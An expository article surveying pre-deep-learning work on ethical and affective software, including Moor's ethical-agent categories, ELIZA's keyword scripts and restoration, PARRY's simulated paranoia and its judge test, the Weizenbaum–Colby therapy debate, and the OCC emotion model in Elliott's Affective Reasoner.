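# Early attempts to give conversational and affective software ethical competence, before deep learning

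## Basic ideas: rules, word lists, cases and computed emotions

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person in natural language. Affective computing is the study of software that recognises, models, expresses or responds to emotion. From the 1960s to the mid-2010s, a fairly small number of researchers tried to make such programs behave well towards their users. They used simple methods: hand-written if-then rules, lists of labelled words, collections of past cases, and basic arithmetic. A few of the programs worked out what would be right in a given situation, but most had a more modest job, such as detecting that a user was annoyed.

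The work started before either of its research fields had a name. In *A Question of Responsibility*, an article for the spring issue of AI Magazine, the science writer Waldrop (1987) called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics". "Machine ethics" became the name of the field that tries to make machines act on ethical considerations. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody somebody's values whether or not their programmers meant them to, so the programmers should consider which ones. He saw an early sign of how this might work in the programs of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, which used ranked lists of goals to guide their reasoning. Such a list could perhaps include ethical goals, though the hard part would be stating precisely what they were.

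One of Carbonell's programs, POLITICS, shows what Waldrop had in mind. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) describes how POLITICS took in a short account of an international event and answered questions about it from a chosen political standpoint. Carbonell loaded a list of a conservative American's goals and entered the news that Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty. The program inferred that the United States would lose military strength, concluded that the treaty was bad for the country and recommended a vote against it. A liberal's list put world peace first and humanitarian aims above a strong defence, but the reasoning procedure stayed the same. A programmer could therefore change the program's values by changing the list, though no part of POLITICS tested whether either list was good.

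Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave affective computing its name. Her technical report *Affective Computing* applied the term to computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion, and the field is usually dated from her 1997 book of the same title. Machine ethics took longer to become established, and in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two of the field's founders, the computer scientist Michael Anderson recalls that around 2000 most people regarded the idea as science fiction. He, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004 at an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence) workshop on organisations of software agents. AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics the next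 year, and Anderson and Anderson (2007) report in *The status of machine ethics* that it brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was.

The period ends in the mid-2010s because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of data, then began to take over language software. In a rule-based system, a program that follows explicit if-then rules, a reader can find the line that produced a reply, which is not possible in a neural network. In Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson objects that deep-learning systems are black boxes built from unvetted data, and he doubts that anyone could guarantee their conduct. Some of the older programs also used learning, however. The contents list of the 2005 symposium (AAAI, 2005) includes a paper on what statistics could do for ethics. Some systems of the time counted phrases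 on Web pages, and the Andersons' MedEthEx and EthEl used examples to determine how to weigh medical duties.

### Emotion, good conduct and moral reasoning

Suppose a person types "I want to stop taking my medicine" into a health chatbot. A program that replies "You sound fed up" has recognised an emotion, or at least printed a sympathetic sentence. A program that prints "Please speak to your doctor before you stop" whenever it meets those words follows a built-in rule of good conduct, and its programmer did the moral thinking in advance. A program that compares the user's right to decide with the harm that may follow, and can report which consideration settled its answer, reasons about what is right. The user might find all three replies equally kind, which is why people confuse the abilities behind them.

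Expressing emotion is the easiest of these abilities to build. For years the Macintosh displayed a smile whenever it started up successfully, and Picard (2003) remarks that few people would have mistaken the smile for a feeling. Expression and feeling are hard to separate in a person, but a machine can express an emotion without feeling it. It can just as easily seem sympathetic without any means of telling right from wrong.

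Emotion still matters to moral decisions, because a good adviser would respond differently to a user who is frightened about stopping the medicine than to one who is exhausted or calm. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor responds to the worry that a machine without empathy will overlook human needs. He argues that designers could give it a database of those needs and the behavioural signs to watch for, so that it could infer what a person needs without feeling anything. On this view, recognising emotion supplies facts for moral reasoning, which another part of the program has to do.

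Moor also supplies the standard vocabulary for how far a machine's ethics goes. He distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner to be on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into its fixed responses | A cash machine that checks the balance and caps the day's withdrawals |
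| Explicit ethical agent | It has general ethical principles or rules and fits them to varied situations | A health chatbot that weighs the user's wishes against likely harm and gives its reason |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

The watch and the cash machine are Moor's examples; the health chatbot is an illustration added here. The chatbot with the fixed line about seeing a doctor belongs in the same category as the cash machine. It may do a lot of good, but nobody should credit it with a moral judgement.

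The difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, as Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. If the doctor rule gains an exception for vitamins, a stricter version for epilepsy drugs and another for children, the collection starts to resemble a principle about preventing harm. A practical way to tell the two kinds of agent apart is to test the software in a situation its author never foresaw. A stored principle may still yield an answer and a reason for it, where separate rules give no answer or a wrong one.

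Moor thought that machine ethics should aim at explicit agents, since implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents too ambitious. In 2007 and again in 2009, he called explicit ethical robots futuristic. That is fair for robots that have to cope with a wide variety of situations, but too strong for narrow programs. Reeves (1989), in *Computing Value Judgments During Story Understanding*, had already described THUNDER, a program that used pragmatic and ethical judgement rules to evaluate the plans of characters in stories as good or bad. THUNDER represented ethical rules explicitly, but applied them to those characters' plans rather than to its own conduct towards a user. More recently, Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the value of Moor's scheme for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

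### One sentence, four techniques

The medicine sentence also shows how the programs worked. The simplest technique is the if-then rule: IF the message contains "stop taking" and a word for medicine, THEN print the advice to see a doctor. The program compares strings of letters without processing their meaning, so it misses "I'm done with these pills" and is wrongly triggered by "I want to stop taking my medicine with milk". The programmer can fix each mistake by adding another rule, but users can always find new phrasings.

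Rules can do better when they test a stored description of the situation instead of the words. Carbonell's rules for POLITICS had four parts: a trigger made of quick tests, an "if" part with tests that might need further inference, a list of actions, and refinements that applied only after everything else had matched. About forty such rules were enough for most of the conflicts he considered. One rule applied when two parties had goals that excluded each other. It recommended that a party threaten something the opponent valued more than the disputed goal, if the party could find such a thing. This is a sensible rule of strategy but hardly a moral one, and it shows that a program can reason elaborately about people's goals without containing any ethics.

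A lexicon is a list of words and phrases, each with a label such as an emotion or a social consequence. In the medicine sentence, the only word likely to appear in a list of emotion words is "want". A crude list might label it positive, and the program would then classify the user as cheerful. A list of consequences works better if it includes "stop taking medicine" under "harm to health", but that entry also matches "I would never stop taking my medicine". Lexicons are quick to extend because adding an entry takes no programming. However, another part of the program must determine what to do about a label.

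Case-based reasoning handles a new problem by finding similar past ones and comparing them. Suppose a program has two stored cases. A woman whose blood-pressure tablets gave her a bad cough wanted to stop taking them, and a nurse helped her arrange a switch. A bus driver with epilepsy wanted to stop his tablets, and the nurse rang his doctor the same day. The user's sentence fits both cases equally well, because all we learn from it is that somebody wants to stop a medicine. The program can, however, list the features on which the stored cases differ and turn these into questions, such as what the medicine is for and whether anyone else could get hurt. The weak spot is how the cases are described. Somebody has to decide that the driver's job belongs in the record and the colour of his tablets does not, so people make much of the moral judgement before the program runs.

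The last technique computes an emotion. Appraisal is the evaluation of an event against a person's goals, standards and tastes, from which an emotion is derived; the OCC model, the scheme that many of these programs adopted, derives some emotions from moral standards. A numerical version can be very short. Give the chatbot the goal that its user stay healthy, with an importance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Enter the effect of stopping the medicine on that goal as −0.5 and the likelihood that the user will really stop as 0.6. Then

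0.8 × (−0.5) × 0.6 = −0.24

The result is negative and the event is in the future, so the program selects "fear" at a strength of 0.24, and a face on the screen looks slightly worried. The same calculation for the user's own goal of being rid of side effects, with an importance of 0.9 and an effect of +0.7, gives about +0.38, which the program would label "hope". The user's hope is stronger than the chatbot's fear. This does not mean the user ought to stop, because the numbers reflect how much each side has at stake by its own assessment, and they are only as accurate as the guesses of whoever entered them.

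Each of these techniques can serve more than one kind of competence. A rule can select a sad face, block an insult or apply a duty, and a number can represent the strength of a fear or the weight of an obligation. Understanding what a program could do therefore requires knowing what its rules, labels, cases and numbers represented.

### Duties that can give way

Several of the later programs took their moral theory from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty is one that binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the situation. The health chatbot's user has a claim to run her own life, so the chatbot's designers have a duty to respect her choice. They also have a duty to prevent harm. If the medicine is a mild cream for dry skin, the duty to respect her choice easily outweighs the duty to prevent harm. If she has epilepsy and drives a bus, it probably does not. A duty that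 is outweighed is still a reason, and it may prevail in another situation.

Asimov's laws, by contrast, have a fixed order. His fictional robots must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders where that first law allows it, and must protect themselves only where both other laws allow it. Moor points out that nearly every human plan carries some risk, so a robot that took the first law seriously might interfere with most of them. Susan Leigh Anderson, in Anderson and colleagues, rejects fixed rankings because they make the top duty absolute, and she agrees with Ross that no duty should be.

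Without the ranking, conflicts between duties are harder to resolve, because Ross's theory includes no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. A person can fall back on judgement, but a program needs a method. In the same interview, Michael Anderson describes starting from cases on which people agree, extracting principles from them for resolving conflicts, and using these to put possible actions in order of preference. If two duties come out nearly level, he would let the machine choose either when time runs out. That seems reasonable for a true tie, but it doesn't help if the duties look level only because the program lacks a fact, such as what the medicine is for.

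A further question, which weighing duties cannot settle, is whether the machine should make the decision at all. Moor imagines a robot that is perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal. She might still, with good reason, prefer to choose it herself.

### Counting right answers

Where a program's task was to put labels on text, researchers could score it with three figures. Suppose 100 messages reach a program that should flag users who mean to stop a medicine, and human readers have found 20 such messages among them. The program flags 16 messages, 12 of them correctly. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, here 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the right answers that it finds, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

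F = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program can't score well just by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 messages would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, while the F-score is 0.33. Plain accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 messages correctly.

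In this form the F-score weights precision and recall equally, but a health service might care more about recall. The program in the example missed eight people who meant to stop their medicine and bothered four who did not, and missing the eight is surely the worse error.

All three figures also depend on the human readers who supplied the right answers. Readers may agree fairly well on whether someone means to stop a medicine, but much less on whether that person should. Moor accepts agreement with human decisions as evidence of ethical competence, but he puts more trust in asking the machine to justify its decisions and judging its answers, because people so often disagree about ethics. A word-list program can score 0.67 on the messages above, but it could justify a flag only by citing the entry that matched.

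## ELIZA and PARRY: scripted conversation and simulated paranoia

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, the best known of the early conversational agents, in the mid-1960s. The program did not weigh duties or produce labels that anyone could score. Weizenbaum then set out to explain how it worked. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) observes that a program stops looking intelligent once somebody explains it and the onlooker thinks "I could have written that".

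ELIZA only rearranged text, following instructions in a separate file called a script. Weizenbaum mentions scripts in English, Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, made the program reply roughly like a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly hands a patient's remarks back for further thought. Weizenbaum picked this role because a psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The user assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, so the program needed no knowledge of the world.

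### From keyword to reply

One line in Weizenbaum's sample conversation is "My mother takes care of me". ELIZA reads such a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. A keyword can have a rank, and the highest-ranking one determines which rules apply. In the DOCTOR script, "computer" has a rank of 50, "my" has a rank of 2, and "I" has none, which counts as 0. The ranks are meant to pick out the most revealing word. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for instance, "everybody" outranks "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind.

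In the sentence about the mother, "my" is the only keyword with rules of its own. During the same pass, the program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which produces YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU.

ELIZA then applies a decomposition rule, a template that cuts the sentence into numbered parts. The first template for "my" requires the word "your" followed, at any distance, by a word that the script tags as a family member. "Mother" has that tag, so the template fits.

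| Part | What the template accepts | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number of words, or none | Nothing |
| 2 | YOUR | YOUR |
| 3 | Any number of words, or none | Nothing |
| 4 | A family member | MOTHER |
| 5 | Any number of words, or none | TAKES CARE OF YOU |

A reassembly rule then builds the reply from these parts. This template has four such rules, and the program cycles through them to avoid repeating itself. The user had also mentioned her mother in the previous line, so the program had already used the first rule (TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY). The second is WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY followed by part 5, so the program prints WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU. This is a good question, but at the same point in the cycle, "My mother is dead" would have produced WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY IS DEAD.

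The most impressive reply in the sample conversation comes at the end. The user types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. This apparently insightful reply comes from a queue of stored sentences. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program also stores a reworded copy of the user's sentence. "Bullies" contains no keyword, so the program printed the oldest sentence in the queue, which was about the boyfriend. It does this only when a counter is in the right state and the queue is not empty. Otherwise it prints one of four stock remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON.

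In the health chatbot's sentence, "I want to stop taking my medicine", "my" outranks "I", so ELIZA applies the rules for "my" first. The sentence doesn't match the family template, and the next template keeps only what follows "your", which the program has substituted for "my". This drops the user's wish to stop, and the first reply in the template's cycle is YOUR MEDICINE. If the user writes "these pills" instead of "my medicine", the program applies the rules for "I" and prints WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO STOP TAKING THESE PILLS. A counsellor might well ask that, but the program contains nothing about whether stopping is dangerous.

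ELIZA contained no ethical reasoning and no model of the user's feelings. The closest thing in its script is two short word lists, one with "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick", the other with "happy", "elated", "glad" and "better". If the user types "I am" and then a word from the first list, ELIZA can reply I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE, followed by that word. Because the template allows any words in between, "I am not sick" gets I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SICK. The program keeps no record that the user is sad, so it cannot take this into account in later replies. Moor's scheme ranks the cash machine higher than ELIZA because the machine's designers built in a safeguard.

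Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, but ELIZA discarded nearly everything it received. He wanted a successor that would build a model of its user. If a man said he was unmarried and later spoke of his wife, the program would infer that he might be widowed or divorced. It would also have to reveal its misunderstandings, which ELIZA's replies were meant to hide.

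### What the original code corrects

Hardly anyone saw Weizenbaum's original program for about fifty years. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written an imitation of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the source code among Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team typed in the code, wrote replacements for a few missing functions and got the program running in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the machine it was written for.

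Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP. Many people believe he used Lisp, the favourite language of artificial intelligence research, because much of what they remember about talking to ELIZA comes from copies. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, read the 1966 article and wrote his own version in Lisp, which spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Home users mostly met descendants of Shrager's BASIC version, which the magazine *Creative Computing* published in 1977.

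The printout also contains a teaching mode that the 1966 article barely mentions. A user who typed a plus sign could add rules, replace them or change a keyword's rank, and then return to the conversation. Lane and colleagues tried it by adding a rule for "hi" and raising its rank above that of "my". ELIZA was easier to change than most accounts suggest, though a person had to enter every change.

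A third correction comes from Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), which argues that Weizenbaum was building a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret each other, and did not intend to invent a chatbot. The 1966 article supports him by proposing experiments in which researchers would make ELIZA's replies steadily worse, to find the point at which a subject stopped believing that a person was typing them. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* repeats the usual description of ELIZA as the first chatbot.

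The restoration also helps check whether Weizenbaum polished the sample conversation, as a sceptic might suspect. A new program written from his description could not do this. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), about a similar revival of the 1950s theorem prover Logic Theorist, points out that a rewrite shows only that the method can work, and that the old code has to be run to show that it worked. The restored ELIZA, using the published script with its misprints corrected, reproduced the conversation except in two places. "I'm depressed" produced gibberish until the team typed "I am", and the reply to the line comparing the program to the user's father contained a stray rule name. Both faults come from features that the article describes but the printout lacks, so Weizenbaum must have had another version. The restored program also crashes when a user types a number.

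### Why people confided in it

Some people who tried ELIZA were, in Weizenbaum's words, "very hard to convince" that it was not human. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. When he suggested recording people's conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short encounter with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

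This habit of crediting simple programs with understanding later became known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum argued in 1966 that the illusion comes mostly from the speaker, who assumes that the other party has background knowledge and reasons for its questions, and defends that assumption until the replies become too odd to excuse. He thought the danger extended well beyond chatbots, because people who wrongly believed that a computer understood could easily trust its judgement too, and people were starting to base important decisions on computer output.

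Weizenbaum's evidence is anecdotal, with no count of users or comparison group. The secretary's request may also mean less than he thought, since people want privacy when they write in a diary without believing that the diary understands them. The story does show that a user can become involved with a program while knowing what it is, so telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them much.

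### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University who knew Weizenbaum, simulated the patient instead of the therapist. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes his program, which became known as PARRY. It plays a 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone and bets on horses. He once beat up a bookmaker for not paying out, then realized that the man might have friends in the underworld. He now believes that the Mafia is after him and wants to find someone he can trust enough to tell. Colby wanted to express a theory of paranoia precisely enough to test it, and he hoped that psychiatrists might one day try out treatments on such a model before using them on patients.

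According to the theory, a paranoid person searches every remark for hostile intent. PARRY did this by matching words and phrases, and it recorded the result as three numbers, each from 0 to 20.

| Variable | Possible starting values | What raises it | Fall after each exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0 or 10 | Physical threats; mention of the Mafia or of topics linked to it | 1 in about three exchanges (0.3 each) |
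| Anger | 0 or 10 | Humiliation or attempts at control | 1 |
| Mistrust | 0 or 15 | Any rise in fear or anger | 0.05 |

In PARRY, a provocation raises fear or anger by a percentage of the gap between the emotion's current level and the maximum of 20, so a second insult adds fewer points than the first. Mistrust rises by half that percentage of its own remaining gap.

In one interview that Colby and colleagues reprint, PARRY declined to discuss the Mafia, and the interviewer then typed "Perhaps you are paranoid about them". To illustrate PARRY's actual formulas with invented figures, suppose that fear stood at 12, anger at 2 and mistrust at 15, and that the remark raised anger by 40 per cent and fear by 25 per cent.

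Anger: 2 + 0.40 × (20 − 2) = 9.2

Fear: 12 + 0.25 × (20 − 12) = 14

Mistrust, for the rise in anger: 15 + 0.5 × 0.40 × (20 − 15) = 16

Mistrust, for the rise in fear: 16 + 0.5 × 0.25 × (20 − 16) = 16.5

(Where the mistrust lines have 0.40 and 0.25, the published formula has the symbol VAR, which elsewhere stands for the level of anger or fear. Inserting the level of anger, 9.2, would send mistrust to 38, so VAR has to mean the size of the rise here.)

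PARRY chose its replies through a series of checks. The first looked for any suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, so when the interviewer used the word "paranoid", the program printed a prepared answer, "YOU WANT TO KEEP ME IN THE HOSPITAL." The later checks looked for references to the Mafia, to sensitive subjects such as the patient's appearance, to topics connected with his fears, and to feelings between him and the interviewer.

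The levels of fear and anger decided the kind of reply only if all of these failed. When fear was high, PARRY gave an evasive reply, asked a suspicious question or ended the interview. When anger was high and fear was lower, it attacked the interviewer. When both were low, it tried to answer the question. The same harmless sentence could therefore get quite different replies. In the reprinted interview, the interviewer next said that mentally ill people should be in hospital. PARRY predicted electric shocks, and the interviewer promised that nobody would do that. By then fear and anger were so high that PARRY printed BYE and stopped.

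If the interviewer had changed the subject instead, the variables in this invented example would have fallen at different speeds. Anger would have returned to 2 after eight calm exchanges and fear to 12 after seven. Mistrust would have taken about two dozen exchanges to settle and would not have fully recovered, because each provocation also raises the lowest level it can reach, here from 15 to about 15.3. High mistrust also changed how PARRY classified remarks. A compliment normally lowered the variables, but it raised anger when mistrust was above a certain level.

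These calculations are a simple case of appraisal, but the program represented only the fictional clerk's emotions, not the interviewer's. It also contained no ethics. When the clerk's anger was high enough, PARRY printed something hostile, and no rule tested whether the interviewer had deserved it.

### Could psychiatrists tell it from a patient?

By early 1971, 25 psychiatrists had interviewed PARRY, and 23 of them had called it paranoid. The other two thought it was brain-damaged because of its trouble with language. Colby and colleagues considered this too informal to count as a test. Later that year, they had judges rate the degree of paranoia in interviews with patients and with versions of the model. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reported a satisfactory resemblance.

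PARRY became famous for an experiment that tested whether psychiatrists could tell it from a paranoid patient. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview one paranoid patient and the program by teletype, without telling them that a program was involved. They then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, explained that one of each pair came from a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong, about what would be expected by chance. Colby and Hilf also tried 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, thinking that people who knew computers might do better. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

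The 41 judges did no better than chance, but with a sample this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 66 per cent correct, so psychiatrists in general might have identified the program nearly two times in three. More than half of those who received the transcripts never answered, and those who did may not have been typical.

The test conditions also favored the program. The judges could not question it, and the interviewers had no reason to ask trick questions. Colby and Hilf admit that their model would fail if knowledgeable judges did the interviewing themselves. One of the transcripts they print shows why the written interviews were hard to judge. Asked how he likes the hospital, PARRY's patient replies that he doesn't communicate very much with others. From most people, that answer would suggest they hadn't followed the question, but from a paranoid patient it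 looks like evasion. Colby's choice of a paranoid patient, like Weizenbaum's choice of a therapist for ELIZA, made failures of understanding look like part of the character.

In *Automating Psychotherapy*, a 1974 letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, Weizenbaum jokingly presented an unresponsive electric typewriter as a perfect model of a child with autism who did not respond to people. No judge could tell their transcripts apart, but the typewriter would explain nothing about autism. PARRY deserves more credit than the typewriter, since it produced suspicious, evasive and hostile replies at roughly the right moments. But the test compared only outputs, so it cannot show that paranoia works by three numbers and a list of prepared sentences, let alone that PARRY was afraid of anything. Nor did it measure whether a program could help a real patient.

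Colby reports in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that people had conducted thousands of interviews with the program over the ARPA network.

### Should a computer be a therapist?

Colby also wanted computers to act as therapists. In *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* (1966), Colby, Watt and Gilbert presented a conversational program of their own and argued that, if the method proved beneficial, it could serve mental hospitals and psychiatric centres short of therapists. A time-shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would help design and run the system, and would no longer have to treat one patient at a time. The three men acknowledged that the program was not yet ready for clinical use.

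The proposal appalled Weizenbaum, and he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* partly in response. He had assumed that one person can help another with emotional troubles only by sharing in the other's experience of them. He felt that a psychiatrist who thought a program could do this job must already see himself as a rule-following information processor. He concluded that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can, and he applied this to the work of judges as well as therapists. He objected most strongly to replacing people in work that involves respect, understanding and love between human beings.

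John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, answered in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He wrote that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could achieve this. Colby kept his view, and late in his career he and his son Peter sold a program called *Overcoming Depression*. The idea reappeared in a later proposal for an automatic therapist that would draw on the Web, and in agents designed to build relationships with their users.

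Some of Weizenbaum's argument would fail against a better program than his best-known example, which anyone could have written. If the trouble is that patients feel understood when they are not, a program that drew the right conclusions from what they told it would deceive them less. Weizenbaum had partly conceded this in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), where he argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. On that view, a program might understand enough for some kinds of therapy. In his 1976 book, he also argued that we should not *now* give computers tasks that require wisdom, because we have no way of making them wise, a reason that would no longer apply if somebody found a way.

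The demand for shared experience is different, because making a program more complex would not give it a childhood or a mother to lose. PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA and had a variable called fear, but it had no more experience of fear than ELIZA did. The premise that help requires shared experience is weak, since some people get help from books and therapists routinely treat conditions they have never had. Whether recovery depends on a fellow sufferer is a question for clinical trials, and McCarthy's reply is a good one on that point.

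Clinical trials could not settle the objection about respect, because a patient might get better and still have been owed a human therapist. As with Moor's meal-choosing robot, competence is not the only consideration. This objection applies even to sophisticated programs, but its strength depends on what the patient would otherwise get. Weizenbaum compared the computer with a good therapist, while Colby compared it with an understaffed hospital where a patient might wait for months. A hospital that dismissed its therapists to save money would be open to Weizenbaum's objection however well the software worked. The objection is much harder to make against a hospital that has no therapist available, or on behalf of a patient who knows what the program is and would rather talk to it.

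## Emotions derived from moral standards: the OCC model and the Affective Reasoner

PARRY's anger was a number that went up when a remark matched a stored insult. Most angry people believe that somebody did something they should not have done. The psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins built this belief into their definition of anger in their 1988 theory, known as the OCC model after their initials.

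### Goals, standards and tastes

Ortony, Clore and Collins argue in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* that emotions depend on how people interpret a situation. Both teams in a World Cup final see the same result, but one is elated and the other devastated. According to the theory, people judge events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects against their tastes. At a wedding, rain can frustrate the couple's goals, a guest who insults the bride can violate their standards, and an ugly cake can offend their tastes.

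A person's emotion depends on what they focus on. Sadness is a bad feeling about an event that has happened, shame is a bad feeling about one's own blameworthy act, and reproach is a bad feeling about someone else's. Reproach doesn't require personal loss, since a passer-by can disapprove of a robbery across the street. The victim also feels distress at losing a wallet, and reproach combined with distress is anger. Other emotions about acts and events combine in the same way.

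| Judgement | Own act | Someone else's act |
|---|---|---|
| Praiseworthy | Pride | Admiration |
| Praiseworthy, and it achieved a goal of one's own | Gratification | Gratitude |
| Blameworthy | Shame | Reproach |
| Blameworthy, and it blocked a goal of one's own | Remorse | Anger |

Each name covers a family of emotions. Annoyance and rage both count as anger, because both involve an unwelcome event and someone to blame for it.

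Under this definition, a program that follows OCC can derive anger only after it has judged an act blameworthy, which requires a standard of right and wrong. Some other emotions in the scheme need no such standard. Gloating, for instance, is pleasure at an event that is bad for somebody else, so a program can compute it from goals and a record of who dislikes whom.

Ortony and colleagues describe standards as "often but not necessarily moral". A piano teacher, for example, may reproach a pupil for sloppy fingering. Standards can also be bad. Suppose a burglar believes that nobody should talk to the police, and his partner's confession sends him to prison. OCC predicts that he will be angry, because he disapproves of the confession and has lost his freedom. A theory of emotion ought to predict this, because people in his position do get angry, but the prediction is no evidence that the partner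 did wrong. Ortony and colleagues also leave open why a person sees a situation one way rather than another, which they consider a problem for psychology in general.

### Taxi drivers with principles

Clark Elliott turned the OCC theory into a working program for his doctorate at Northwestern University. *The Affective Reasoner* (Elliott, 1992) describes a simulation of Chicago-area taxi drivers who pick up passengers, sit in traffic and get speeding tickets, and who react emotionally to these events and to one another. Elliott extended the original OCC list of 22 emotion types to 24. A researcher set up the drivers in files of Lisp code and then watched them on a map, so the 1992 program was not a conversational agent.

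The program stores each driver's goals, standards and preferences as patterns, which it compares with events. Suppose Tom gets a speeding ticket. The simulation labels the situation by type, and the program retrieves Tom's patterns for that type. The pattern for his goal of avoiding tickets matches, so the program marks the event as undesirable for Tom in a record with nine slots, and one of its 24 emotion rules derives distress from the record.

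If Tom also holds the principle that the police should not stop a driver who is going at the same speed as everyone else, a second pattern matches, and the program marks the policeman's act as blameworthy and records him as the agent responsible. It then merges the two records and produces anger, which replaces the distress and the reproach. Elliott calls this replacement arbitrary, since it is hard to say whether an angry person feels all three. Tom's friend Harry, who saw what happened, can feel sorry for him without having any goal of his own about speeding tickets.

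Elliott found that the program needed some standards that an agent can only violate and others that an agent can only live up to. If John sees one stranger rob another, he feels reproach, but he does not admire strangers who pass each other without a robbery. Sarah admires a man who runs into a fire to save a dog, but she would not have blamed him for staying outside. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish duties from good deeds beyond duty, and Elliott needed a distinction like this even to model emotions correctly.

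The program then chooses how the driver shows the emotion. It has about 60 possible responses for each of the 24 emotion types, in roughly twenty categories that range from trembling or turning red to planning revenge. A driver's temperament determines which categories are open to him, so two drivers may both resent a small tip while one is rude to the passenger and the other smiles. The program usually picks one response from each open category and drops any that clash, such as jumping up and down while quietly reflecting. It does not check the chosen responses against the driver's own standards before he acts, so a driver who disapproves of rudeness can still be rude when he is angry.

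Drivers can also work out what other drivers feel. When Harry sees Tom swear and shake his fist, the program uses case-based reasoning, comparing these signs with stored cases, to classify Tom as angry. It then looks for a goal or standard that would explain the anger and adds it to Harry's picture of Tom. In one episode, Harry wrongly assumes that Dick shares Tom's fear of a seedy-looking passenger and offers to take the fare instead. Dick keeps the passenger, so Harry revises his picture of Dick.

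### One touchdown, two fans

Elliott also used the program to simulate a football game. Illinois will win if it can stop Northwestern's last play. The Illinois coach believes a cautious defence would probably work, but he wants to show his team's strength by beating Northwestern at the line. His plan fails, and Northwestern scores in the last second to win.

Tom supports Northwestern. To evaluate his goal, the program retrieves the pattern for touchdowns, confirms that almost no time is left and that Northwestern is one of the teams, and then checks who won. Dick supports Illinois, so the same facts block his goal. Each fan also has a standard for coaches. Tom thinks they should win at all costs, while Dick admires a coach who takes on the opponent's strength directly. Elliott then swaps the two standards and changes nothing else.

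| Fan | Result of the game | Standard for coaches | Verdict on the coach | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Good | Win at all costs | Blameworthy | Joy and reproach |
| Dick | Bad | Show your strength | Praiseworthy | Distress and admiration |
| Tom, after the swap | Good | Show your strength | Praiseworthy | Gratitude |
| Dick, after the swap | Bad | Win at all costs | Blameworthy | Anger |

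The coach does the same thing in every row, but the fans judge him differently because Elliott gave them different standards. Carbonell could similarly reverse POLITICS's opinion by loading another list of goals. The Affective Reasoner applies either standard equally well and has no procedure for comparing them.

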